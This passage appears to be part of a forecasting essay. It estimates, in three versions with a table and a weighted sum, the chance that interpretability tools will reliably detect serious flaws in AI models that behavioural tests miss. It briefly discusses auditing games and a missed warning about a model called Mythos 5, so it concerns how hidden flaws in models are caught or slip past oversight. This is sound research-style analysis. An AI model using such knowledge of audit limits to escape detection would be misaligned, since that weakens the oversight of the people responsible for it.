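The starting rate already accounts for the chance that nobody demonstrates a benefit, but not for this version's unusual requirements, which include single answers, sound models and a limit on false alarms. A tool that does well in an ordinary auditing game has perhaps an even chance of also meeting these requirements, which brings the forecast to 14%.

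The strict version is about safety, where the record is worse. Counting only safety uses gave 8%, and doubling that for the same reason as before gives 16%, or odds of 0.19. Multiplying the odds by 0.6 for the missed warning about Mythos 5 gives a probability of about 10% that interpretability will demonstrably catch some serious flaw that behavioural tests miss. The strict version also requires interpretability to catch more than half of at least five such flaws, and someone to publish the count. A one in five chance of that seems generous, and multiplying it by the 10% gives 2%.

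| Version | Starting rate | Estimate | Range | What would raise it | What would lower it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 60% | 95% | 90–97% | A public promise to include interpretability evidence in every system card | A major release in early 2027 without any |
| Middle | 40% | 14% | 8–25% | A blind test with sound models in which white-box tools beat the best black-box ones | White-box tools losing again with a much stronger agent as the investigator |
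| Strict | 16% | 2% | 0.5–5% | A system card describing a serious flaw that interpretability found first and other evidence then confirmed | Another serious incident of which interpretability gave no warning |

The middle range runs from 8% to 25%, depending on the judgments used. The low end uses a ratio of 0.3 for the results of 2026 and a 40% chance of meeting the extra demands. The high end uses a ratio of 0.7 for those results, a ratio of 1.5 for the change of priorities and a 60% chance of meeting the demands.

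The estimate is lower than the 30% probability that NLAs will add at least 10 percentage points to an auditor's success rate. An improvement from 12% to 25% would satisfy that forecast, but the auditor would still miss three quarters of the flaws.

If the deadline is the start of 2027, the lenient version has probably already been met for 2026 models, based on Anthropic's statement about its system cards. The other two versions have well under a 1% chance, since a suitable test would have to appear within weeks. If the lenient version also required most assessments at OpenAI to include interpretability evidence, a probability near 40% would be more reasonable, given how OpenAI describes its current methods.

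### A forecast for the original sentence

A forecaster may still have to give a number for Amodei's sentence as he wrote it, without knowing how a judge will read it. One way is to weight the three versions by how likely the judge is to choose each. The middle version seems closest to the words "reliably detect", and the strict one is closer to the brain scan that Amodei described. A judge who accepted the lenient version would have to treat contributing evidence as the same thing as detecting most problems, but people who assess their own goals sometimes make that kind of allowance. With weights of 15%, 50% and 35%,

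$$0.15 \times 0.95 + 0.50 \times 0.14 + 0.35 \times 0.02 \approx 22\%$$

About two thirds of that 22% comes from the possibility of a lenient judge. If the forecaster learned that Anthropic would judge the goal itself, and so raised the weight on the lenient version to 30% and lowered the others to 40% and 30%, the forecast would rise to about 35%. Doubling the probability of meeting the middle version would raise the forecast only to 29%, and would take a very good year for auditing tools.
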